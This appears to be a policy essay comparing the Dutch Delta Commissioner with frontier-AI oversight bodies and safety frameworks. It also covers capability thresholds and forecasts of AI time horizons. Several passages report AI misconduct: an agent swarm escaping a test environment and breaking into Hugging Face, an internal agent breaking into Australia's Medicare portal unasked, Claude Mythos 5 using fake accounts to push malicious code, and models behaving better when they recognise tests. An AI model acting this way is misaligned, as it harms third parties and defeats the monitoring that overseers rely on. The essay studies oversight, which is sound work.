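Van Buuren and Teisman found that Kuijken and his office had reinforced each other so much that nobody could tell which had contributed what. People in the sector summed up the position as "no power, much force", and Veld and colleagues thought that he owed his influence to being an honest broker with good arguments. Two successors, Glas and Verdaas, have since kept the programme going, which suggests that it does not depend on one person. It is uncertain whether they have had as much influence. Glas's advice on housing and Verdaas's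 on the fund had limited success, though they also asked for harder things than Kuijken did in the planning years.

The memory of the 1953 flood is the explanation people mention most readily. Several of those who spoke to Veld and colleagues said that flood protection was in the DNA of all Dutch people. But the OECD, after a year of talks with more than 150 people, found a striking "awareness gap". Dutch citizens took their safety for granted, and many did not know whether they lived on a flood plain or what the evacuation policy was. The OECD attributed this to trust in government and the absence of a major flood since 1953, and worried that people might become less willing to pay for protection. The memory of 1953 may make voters accept spending on dikes when somebody proposes it, but it did not keep the dikes up to standard. In 2006, when the memory was at least as fresh, a quarter of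 the defences failed their audit.

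## Bodies that monitor frontier AI, compared with the commissioner

The Delta Commissioner cannot give orders, but he has a statutory role, a paid office and a yearly reply from the cabinet. Hardly any of the bodies that monitor frontier AI have all three, and their jobs differ. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government teams that test models. The European Union's AI Office enforces a law, and a scientific panel advises it. The International AI Safety Report summarises research for governments, and METR is a private non-profit that evaluates models and investigates incidents.

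In late 2026 they compare with the commissioner as follows:

| Body | Basis in law | Security of the post | Right to information | Money | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta Commissioner | Delta Act | Up to seven years, renewable; the cabinet can end it | Data that others must by law give ministers | Delta Fund | The cabinet, through the yearly programme |
| UK AISI | No statute of its own | Officials in a ministry | None; companies cooperate voluntarily | Ministry budget | Nobody |
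| US CAISI | No statute of its own; bill drafted in 2026 | Officials in a ministry | None; companies cooperate voluntarily | Yearly budget from Congress | Nobody |
| EU AI Office | AI Act | Officials in the European Commission | Can demand documents and test models | EU budget | Developers, who risk fines |
| EU scientific panel | AI Act | Fixed terms, with rules on independence | Only through the Commission | EU budget | Nobody; the Commission may act |
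| International AI Safety Report | Agreement between governments | No legal protection | None; relies mainly on published research | Mainly the British government | Nobody |
| METR | Private non-profit | Its own board decides | What companies agree to share | Mainly donations | Nobody |

### Two testers that depend on goodwill

AISI, founded in November 2023, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its two directors can write to the prime minister, as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) did in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, but no statute requires him to reply.

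Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. They also point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. This became a practical problem in September 2026, when the White House asked American developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the justification: "Because they're American companies."

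The interruption lasted 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the US government had dropped its request. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told parliament the next day that his government had spent weeks in talks with the developers and the US to keep the institute's access. Narayan said in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that AISI's scientists were by then testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

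The seventeen-day interruption did little harm this time. But a foreign government had stopped the tests with a request, and AISI had no right to insist that they continue. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) examined this weakness. It found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

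CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the US Department of Commerce. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, it began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and survived the change from the Biden to the Trump administration with a new name and mission statement. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the new center as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". The Delta Commissioner's office has also survived several changes of government, but his tasks are set by statute, so a minister cannot change them by announcement.

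CAISI is also short of money. Its share of the 2026 budget is $10 million, according to *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to give the center its own statute, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year (FedScoop, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, agreed at a hearing that it could use more (FedScoop, 2026).

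No one has to publish the center's findings either, whereas the Dutch cabinet cannot withhold the commissioner's advice. In June, the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) announced a letter to two senior White House officials, asking for the center to resume publishing its evaluations of frontier models. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing such models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that it had not released the text.

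Congress may strengthen the center's position. A bill text of 22 June 2026 from the House Science Committee (2026) includes a clause on the director's post and provides for a possible study of whether the center needs more authority and money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that a statute would protect the center from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. Another bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would in effect let the center continue its present work with more stability and slightly more money. That would be an improvement, but developers could still decline to cooperate.

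### European powers and the scientific panel's alerts

The European Commission set up the AI Office in January 2024. The EU's AI Act, adopted that year, gives the Commission powers over the most capable models, and the Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. The Delta Commissioner has no comparable powers. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

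But the AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also promotes the European AI industry and conducts trade policy with the United States. The office's officials cannot publish advice against their superiors the way the Delta Commissioner can write to a minister.

The scientific panel's experts must be independent of AI developers. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the legal criteria for a model with systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but it does not have to.

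The panel is the closest counterpart to the Dutch Signal Group, with one advantage, which is that it can raise an alert at any time instead of waiting for a yearly report. But the Signal Group's members work for the institutes that collect the data, while the panel has to ask the Commission to request information from a developer, and the Commission can refuse. The panel therefore needs evidence to justify its request, and that evidence will be hardest to find for models that a company uses only internally.

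The governments at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, commissioned the International AI Safety Report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. Like the UN's climate reports, it gives governments a shared account of the research, but it does not recommend policies. It depends on what researchers and companies have made public.

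METR often has more direct access to the evidence. OpenAI brought it in to investigate a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of the company's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published a detailed report in late August, but it had access only because OpenAI had invited it.

### Who holds the measurements

Two Dutch state agencies, KNMI and Rijkswaterstaat, measure sea level without needing anyone's permission, and sceptics can check their figures against those of other North Sea countries. The water boards report on their own dikes, but an inspectorate reviews those reports. AI developers, by contrast, run their own models, keep the logs and decide which outsiders may see them. Outside researchers can test released models, but the most worrying behaviour may come from a model the company has not released.

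This happened in Australia. On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, without the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. There it retrieved both public and non-public data. The timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. (The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had at first dated the breach to 18 July.)

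The documents make it possible to divide up the delay:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it, made by 12 August | At most 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the government on 10 September | At least 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office and the cybersecurity coordinator | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It then sent its warning to an address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff at Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability.

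Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government and called the way it did so unacceptable, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that its models had taken actions it did not intend. In its email, the company said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, agreed that the data were not particularly sensitive but was more worried that nobody had asked the agent to break in.

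A rule requiring quick disclosure would have removed only part of this delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within three days of recording the breach, the government would have known by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The first 54 days would have passed anyway, unless the law also required companies to search their logs for such breaches. Australian agencies had not detected the breach either. Even after the email, ministers were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September.

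The government was responsible for nine of the days, and an AI commissioner could have helped with those without any new power over companies. OpenAI would have had an obvious person to write to, and that person could have told the prime minister's office the same day.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even when a company gives an outside evaluator access, the evaluator depends on employees to explain what it is looking at. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation and that Balesni had also worked on it.

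OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini of a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) carried a public statement of 9 October in which the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

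The three researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang was told that she was dismissed for opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes that all three lost their jobs for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied telling the press about concerns over the monitoring of a new model. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access.

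Outsiders can't settle this from what the two sides have published. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting confidential information, and an employee can break a sensible rule while doing useful safety work. But OpenAI wrote the rule, investigated the alleged violations and decided on the penalty. The evaluator also lost its contact when Korbak left. Other employees who deal with auditors can't easily tell from OpenAI's explanation what they are allowed to say, so their safest course is to say less.

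A water board engineer is in a better position when talking to an inspector, because the law requires the assessment they are discussing. The Commons committee listed weak protection for whistleblowers among the ten gaps it found in Britain's rules on AI. Protection after a dismissal is useful, but a law could also state in advance what employees may tell an official evaluator.

### An AI commissioner, clause by clause

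A country that wanted an AI commissioner could start from the Delta Act:

| Clause of the Delta Act | Would it transfer? | Change for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Direct line to the minister; cabinet agrees to the appointment | As written | None |
| Term of at most seven years, renewable once | Partly | Add a minimum term and grounds for dismissal |
| Yearly proposal, monitoring and advice | Partly | Report every three months, and warn at any time |
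| Data that others must by law give ministers | No | Let the commissioner demand information from developers |
| Regular consultation with provinces, water boards and municipalities | Yes, with other parties | Developers, evaluators, and operators of hospitals, power grids and other essential services |
| Ban on other posts in the field | Partly | Cover shares in AI companies, and jobs there for some time after leaving |
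| Six detailed years and twelve in outline | No | About one detailed year and two in outline |
| Programme shows how it uses the advice | Yes | Add a deadline and a duty to give reasons |
| Programme appears with the budget | As written | None |

The clause on information needs the most revision. Where no law requires AI developers to report anything, the same clause would entitle a commissioner to almost no information. The new clause should cover models used internally as well as released ones, because an internal agent caused the Medicare breach. It should also let the commissioner test models, read incident logs and speak with employees in confidence.

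Reports also have to be more frequent, though the yearly presentation on budget day should stay. The Medicare breach, the break-in at Hugging Face and the White House's request about AISI all happened between June and September 2026. A commissioner who reported only once a year could have learned about all three after the ministers had dealt with them.

Whether an AI commissioner should be able to punish companies is less obvious. Like a water board, a developer might report a near miss sooner to someone without that power. But water boards are public bodies with no competitors, while a developer that admits a problem may lose customers to a rival that keeps quiet. It is probably best for a commissioner to collect information and advise, and for a separate regulator to impose penalties. American aviation has a similar system, in which pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation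 to a programme run by NASA can avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The law could give developers the same kind of relief for prompt reports but still punish them for hiding an incident.

### What others have proposed

Published proposals mostly concern powers over companies. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both houses of the British Parliament, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) in September. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the committee wants a new oversight body "with teeth" and regulation of the whole AI supply chain. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made recommendations on statutory access to models, independent checks of safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop a release. It also considered a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

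In his October statement, Narayan promised a British government plan for responding when AI agents cause serious harm, and was considering how companies could report near misses. Within days, the government had tabled a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms, wherever in the world they are.

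Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to rely less on testing models before release, because its access to them is insecure. They want it to do more to build up a British industry of independent evaluators and to research how to verify claims about AI. This would make the institute less vulnerable to a sudden loss of access. But the independent evaluators' access would also be insecure, unless the law required developers to provide it.

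An inspector with strong powers can find out that a model is dangerous, but most of these proposals give nobody the job of getting hospitals, power companies and several ministries to prepare for it, or of telling parliament each year which of them have not. An office like the Dutch commissioner's would do both. In Britain, part of this work now falls to an AI Taskforce that reports directly to the prime minister. A future prime minister could presumably dissolve it without asking parliament.

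### Paying for it from a fund or a levy

The Dutch solution would be a separate budget fund reserved for monitoring AI. Being able to carry over unspent money helps with slow dike projects, but it would be much less useful here because monitoring costs are mostly salaries and computing time, which must be paid every year. The fund would also be as exposed to cuts as the Delta Fund, particularly since the next year's evaluations are seldom under contract.

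A levy would have AI developers pay for their own oversight, and the amounts are small for this industry. If the companies covered earned a combined 100 billion dollars a year, a levy of 0.1% would raise 100 million, about what Obernolte thinks CAISI needs. Income would also grow with the industry and, as with the Dutch water boards' taxes, oversight would not have to compete with schools for funding.

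The EU's Digital Services Act charges very large online platforms a yearly supervisory fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. A platform that makes a loss therefore pays nothing, however much supervision it requires. Several AI developers also spend more than they earn, so a levy on them should depend on revenue or on the computing power they use for training. Meta and TikTok challenged the Commission's method for calculating the EU fee, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled in their favour because the Commission had set out the method in the wrong kind of legal act.

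A levy could also make the monitor dependent on the companies it watches. If one developer paid 40 of the 100 million, officials might hesitate to recommend a measure that would drive it out of the country. Parliament can reduce this risk by setting the rate in law and having the tax authority collect the money, so that the commissioner never negotiates with those who pay. The most robust arrangement would be to put the levy into a ring-fenced fund, with a minimum guaranteed by the national budget. A cabinet could still change the law, but it would have to do so openly.

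### Capture, secrets, pay and reach

An AI commissioner could end up serving the industry. A monitor without legal powers has to stay on good terms with the companies that grant it access, and may soften its findings to do so. A right to information reduces this pressure, and so does a ban on leaving the post to work directly for a developer. Capture by politicians is at least as likely. Transformer describes senior figures in the Trump administration competing for control over AI policy, some of them making demands that suit the industry. A fixed term and a duty to publish would help protect the commissioner from both industry and political pressure.

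Companies will object that the commissioner's staff could leak trade secrets, or that hackers could steal them. The risk is serious because a copy of a leading model would be valuable to criminals and foreign governments. But the staff rarely need a copy. They can test a model on the company's own computers and publish their conclusions without the technical details. The EU's AI Act already obliges officials to protect confidential information. Clear legal rules might even help companies. According to the dismissed researchers' letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, which suggests that employees now sometimes have to decide for themselves what is safe to share.

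Pay is a problem for any government that competes with AI developers for staff. If one specialist cost 300,000 dollars a year, including overheads, CAISI's 10 million dollars would pay for about 33 people, with nothing left for computing time. AISI has still recruited more than 100 technical specialists at salaries below the private sector's, so some good people will accept less for interesting public work. They may be less willing if the institute loses access to the newest models, which is part of what makes the work interesting.

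The hardest objection to answer is that one country can't reach most developers. The Commons committee noted that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the advanced models. Britain can claim the right to inspect any company, anywhere, but can enforce it only against those that have staff or assets in Britain or want to sell there. The EU can threaten to shut companies out of a larger market. Smaller countries would have to cooperate, for example by accepting each other's tests, and would still depend on the US and Chinese governments.

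The Dutch are in a similar position on the Rhine, where they depend on German dikes. They measure the river where it enters the country and prepare for the water that arrives. A small country can do some of this with AI by watching its own networks for agents that break in, testing the models its hospitals and ministries buy, and practising its response. Australia's inquiry into the Medicare breach will also examine why the country's security agencies failed to notice it.

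## Thresholds and agreed responses for frontier AI

The Dutch know roughly how far the sea can rise before IJmuiden needs pumps. The equivalent tipping point for frontier AI is the capability level at which present safeguards no longer keep the risk acceptable. For example, a filter that stops amateurs from getting help with a known poison may be good enough until a model can help a well-funded team develop a new one.

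Where this tipping point lies depends on both a model's capability and what people let it do. A company could reach it without building anything new, for example by giving its existing agents access to the systems that train their successors. Someone also has to decide what risk is acceptable. Dutch flood policy starts from a yearly chance of death of 1 in 100,000, but no parliament has adopted a comparable figure for AI.

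### Rules that developers write for themselves

For now, developers mostly make this decision in their frontier safety frameworks, documents that state which capabilities or risks call for which safeguards. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds. The first covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical and biological weapons, and the second covers models that can replace the few specialists needed to develop new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and skill to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research,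 including research on AI.

Only the research threshold is close to numerical. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It will also treat it as crossed if AI progress runs at twice its earlier pace, automation plausibly explains much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. At twice the pace, one year brings two years of progress, so if the effective scale of models normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold.

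The frameworks differ from the dike standards mainly in who controls each step:

| Rule | Who sets the threshold | Who measures | What must follow | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic | Its own experts; the chief executive and a responsible officer decide | A risk report every three to six months; delay only in certain competitive situations | Its board, after consulting a trust |
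| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI | Its own teams; an internal group advises and the leadership decides | Safeguards before release at the "high" level, and during development at "critical" | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Its own teams | A response plan after an early warning; a safety case before release | Google DeepMind |
| Dutch dike standard | The government | Dike managers, checked by an inspectorate | Every section meets its standard by 2050 | The government, after advice from the Council of State |

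Google DeepMind's design is the closest to the two values of a dike section. Its early-warning tests have an alert level, which should be reached when a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Anthropic's first policy also had a fixed sixfold margin, which the company dropped in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing could not support a precise figure. It also lengthened one of its testing intervals from three months to six, since frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. Both reasons are sensible, but without a fixed margin, people outside the company have more difficulty telling when preparations should begin.

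Outside checks on frontier AI are also weaker than those on dikes. Anthropic has to commission an outside review only if a model has crossed the research threshold and the public version of the risk report leaves out important information. The trust that appoints part of Anthropic's board can also request one.

### Anthropic removes its commitment to pause

Anthropic's earlier rule was stricter. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in such a case.

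Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, no longer contained this commitment. Anthropic now lists the safeguards it plans to apply regardless of what its competitors do, and separately lists more ambitious safeguards for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

Anthropic wrote that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials did not settle the question, partly because they took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

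Anthropic also pointed to a political climate hostile to regulation and to the need for safeguards that no single company could provide. It cited a study in which the research organisation RAND judged protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". It argued that if one careful developer stopped while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace. An executive quoted by Semafor saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

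According to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that safety commitments from any AI developer were worthless. Many expected Anthropic to keep making some effort, as long as it didn't interfere much with business.

Anthropic's argument that thresholds are ambiguous is weaker than its argument that some safeguards are impossible for one company to achieve. When the company was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards, so a rule can work in doubtful cases. But a company that promises to pause until it has achieved impossible safeguards is promising to stop permanently, and if it would not keep that promise, it is better to admit that. Still, Anthropic changed the rule before it had ever had to pause, so outsiders now have less reason to rely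 on its next one.

A developer can also slow down without having promised to. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that by September both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents. Anthropic still commits to delay if it has a clear lead with a model beyond the research threshold, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can keep catastrophic risk contained. The policy does not commit Anthropic to any delay when several developers are equally advanced and one of them is careless, which is when a rule would be most useful.

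### A threshold in dispute

The research threshold got its first serious test in November 2026. At the start of the month, Anthropic wrote in an investor filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later METR, which had unusually wide access to the company's internal data, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read the assessment as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version.

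The published estimate can't settle the matter because its range, which Mowshowitz (2026) gives in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, includes the threshold of 2. Other evidence might narrow this down, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. In a companion study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, and found it plausible that they had already crossed their early-warning threshold.

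Anthropic added the threshold in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, rewrote it in February 2026 and adjusted it in April and July. Under the July version, steady progress does not count as crossing the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic argues, fairly, that such a trend need not speed up, and it publishes a list of its changes. But the company redefined the threshold less than four months before telling investors that it might soon cross it. Dutch ministers, by contrast, must consult the Council of State before they relax a dike standard.

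If Anthropic had declared that it had crossed the threshold, the consequences would have been limited. The company would have needed an outside review if it redacted much of its next risk report, and it promises several projects on security and internal monitoring. It would have had to stop training only if one of the two competitive situations applied.

### What the laws make binding

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Developers can be fined up to a million dollars per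 violation.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on condition of amendments that brought it close to the Californian law. The amended Act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories define risk levels in advance, allow a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They also estimate when their models will exceed the highest level reached so far, which a planner needs to know to work out when a response is due.

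The state laws may not last in their present form, because Congress can override them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) discusses a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal law that would have displaced much state law. Mowshowitz did not think the draft was clearly better than passing no federal law.

Unlike the dike standards, the American laws leave the content of a rule largely to the developer, requiring only that it have one and follow it. A company in California can raise its own threshold for action if it publishes a justification. Anthropic covers its obligations under SB 53 in a separate document, so departing from its better-known policy does not automatically break the law. The European code is closer to the Dutch model because a regulator can challenge a developer's judgement, but the developer still proposes the level of risk it considers acceptable.

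### Tenfold growth between yearly reports

METR measures progress with a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. For public models it now reaches up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Over a year, the growth is:

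2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

An annual report would therefore cover models with ten times the horizon of those in the previous issue. Even Anthropic's latest risk report can be seven months out of date, because the reports may appear six months apart and describe the company's models as they were 30 days before publication. The horizon would grow almost fourfold in that time.

The formula for the latest decision date applies here too. Suppose, as an illustration, that present safeguards fail once models reach eight times today's horizon, which would be 216 hours, or more than five working weeks. Models would reach that point after three doublings, in 10.8 months. If better safeguards take 18 months to develop and install, the developer should have decided on them 7.2 months ago.

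When the sea rises at a constant rate, the trigger lies a fixed distance below the threshold. With steady doubling it is a fixed fraction:

trigger = threshold ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

| Lead time | Trigger as a share of the threshold | Decision due in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 56% | In 7.8 months |
| 6 months | 31% | In 4.8 months |
| 12 months | 10% | 1.2 months ago |
| 18 months | 3% | 7.2 months ago |

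The trigger for the response with an 18-month lead time would have been a horizon of less than seven hours, a quarter of today's level. The developer would have had to start an expensive project when its models had reached 3% of the dangerous level, and few boards or ministers would be convinced of the need to start so early. With a three-month lead time, the developer could wait until its models were more than halfway to the dangerous level.

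### How to gain time

Continuous monitoring removes the wait for the next report. The horizon can grow by a factor of 1.8 between quarterly reports, but it hardly grows between daily measurements. The 18-month response is still overdue, however often the horizon is measured.

An earlier trigger gives more time to respond but causes more false alarms. As with the Dutch signposts, a weak signal could be enough for small steps, such as starting to design a safeguard or restricting what AI agents may do inside the company. Withdrawing a widely used product should require much stronger evidence.

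Preparation usually helps more, because it shortens the lead time. In the example, a developer that had already built and tested its stricter safeguards, and needed only three months to install them, would have 7.8 months left. It could prepare stronger filters, access rules for trusted users, or barriers between an AI system and the code that trains its successor. Some of this work would turn out to be unnecessary, just as reserving land for a river channel is unnecessary if the channel is never dug.

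These measures also need continued testing. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) mentions that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the coverage of its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. At the current pace, the time horizon grows about eightfold in eleven months. Water boards practise closing their locks because a measure that exists on paper may not work when it is needed.

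Unlike dike managers, developers can also slow the change itself. If the doubling time rose from 3.6 to 7.2 months today, models would reach the example's threshold in 21.6 months. The decision on the safeguards that take 18 months to put in place would then be due in 3.6 months instead of being 7.2 months late. A pause works even faster because a company can stop a training run within days. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it gave up the pre-agreed response with the shortest lead time, which could have been used while slower measures were being prepared.

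### Whether the measurements are good enough

The calculations above depend on what a time horizon measures. Each centimetre of sea level is the same size, but equal multiples of a time horizon can represent different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps are tenfold. The difficulty of reaching a threshold at "eight times today's level" therefore depends on what today's level is.

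METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more certain than its estimate of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times behind METR's figures. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would move the date in the example by about a month. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the danger really began at 216 hours, an error of that size in today's horizon would move the date more than four months earlier or later.

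Some sceptics think the error is far larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google on tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At the current pace, a 33-fold gap equals about 18 months of progress. The overdue decision in the example would then be due in 11 months.

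The right figure to use depends on the risk. Naam's comparison is relevant to automated research, because real research is messy and a company that wants to hand it over to AI needs the AI to be right most of the time. The comparison is less reassuring about hacking, where an agent can try a thousand times and needs to succeed only once.

METR's update gives some support to the sceptics on research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can most easily train models on tasks whose answers a computer can check, so a measure built on those tasks may overstate how soon AI could choose good research directions.

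Developers also run out of difficult tests. The same security blog reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have become too easy for its models, and that the company is now less confident in its "low" rating for this risk. Other evidence can be thin. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report that relied partly on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

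Measuring a river does not change its flow, but an AI model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. During an evaluation by AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer Claude models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being tested. If the models knew, the measured danger could fall while the real danger stayed the same. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

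In METR's October review of the same report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low in July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light. It used only the internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing.

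If the risk from frontier AI is low mainly because models can't yet do enough damage, it will stay low only while that is true, just as a dike that is safe because the river is low will not stay safe when the water rises. Capabilities are growing so fast that evidence from July may not be valid the following spring.

### The cost of acting alone

Suppose a three-month delay costs a developer $2 billion in lost business and reduces the expected damage to society by $10 billion. Society gains from the delay. But if the developer would bear only 5% of the damage, waiting saves it $0.5 billion and costs it $2 billion. Some of its customers may also move to a less careful rival, which reduces the benefit to everyone else.

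A water board doesn't have this problem, because it has no competitors and shares the cost of its dikes. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no AI company can slow down on its own without regulation. They have an interest in this argument, since it excuses them from acting first, but it is largely correct. A rule that applied to every developer would remove most of the competitive loss, though a purely national rule would not bind foreign rivals.

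Competition also makes it harder to agree on such a rule. Cotra argues that companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from what they publish, because social and legal obstacles make it hard to share details privately. Common standards therefore require companies to publish more. But other companies may be able to use data on how well a safeguard works to build a stronger model, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions in November.

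### Should triggers be binding?

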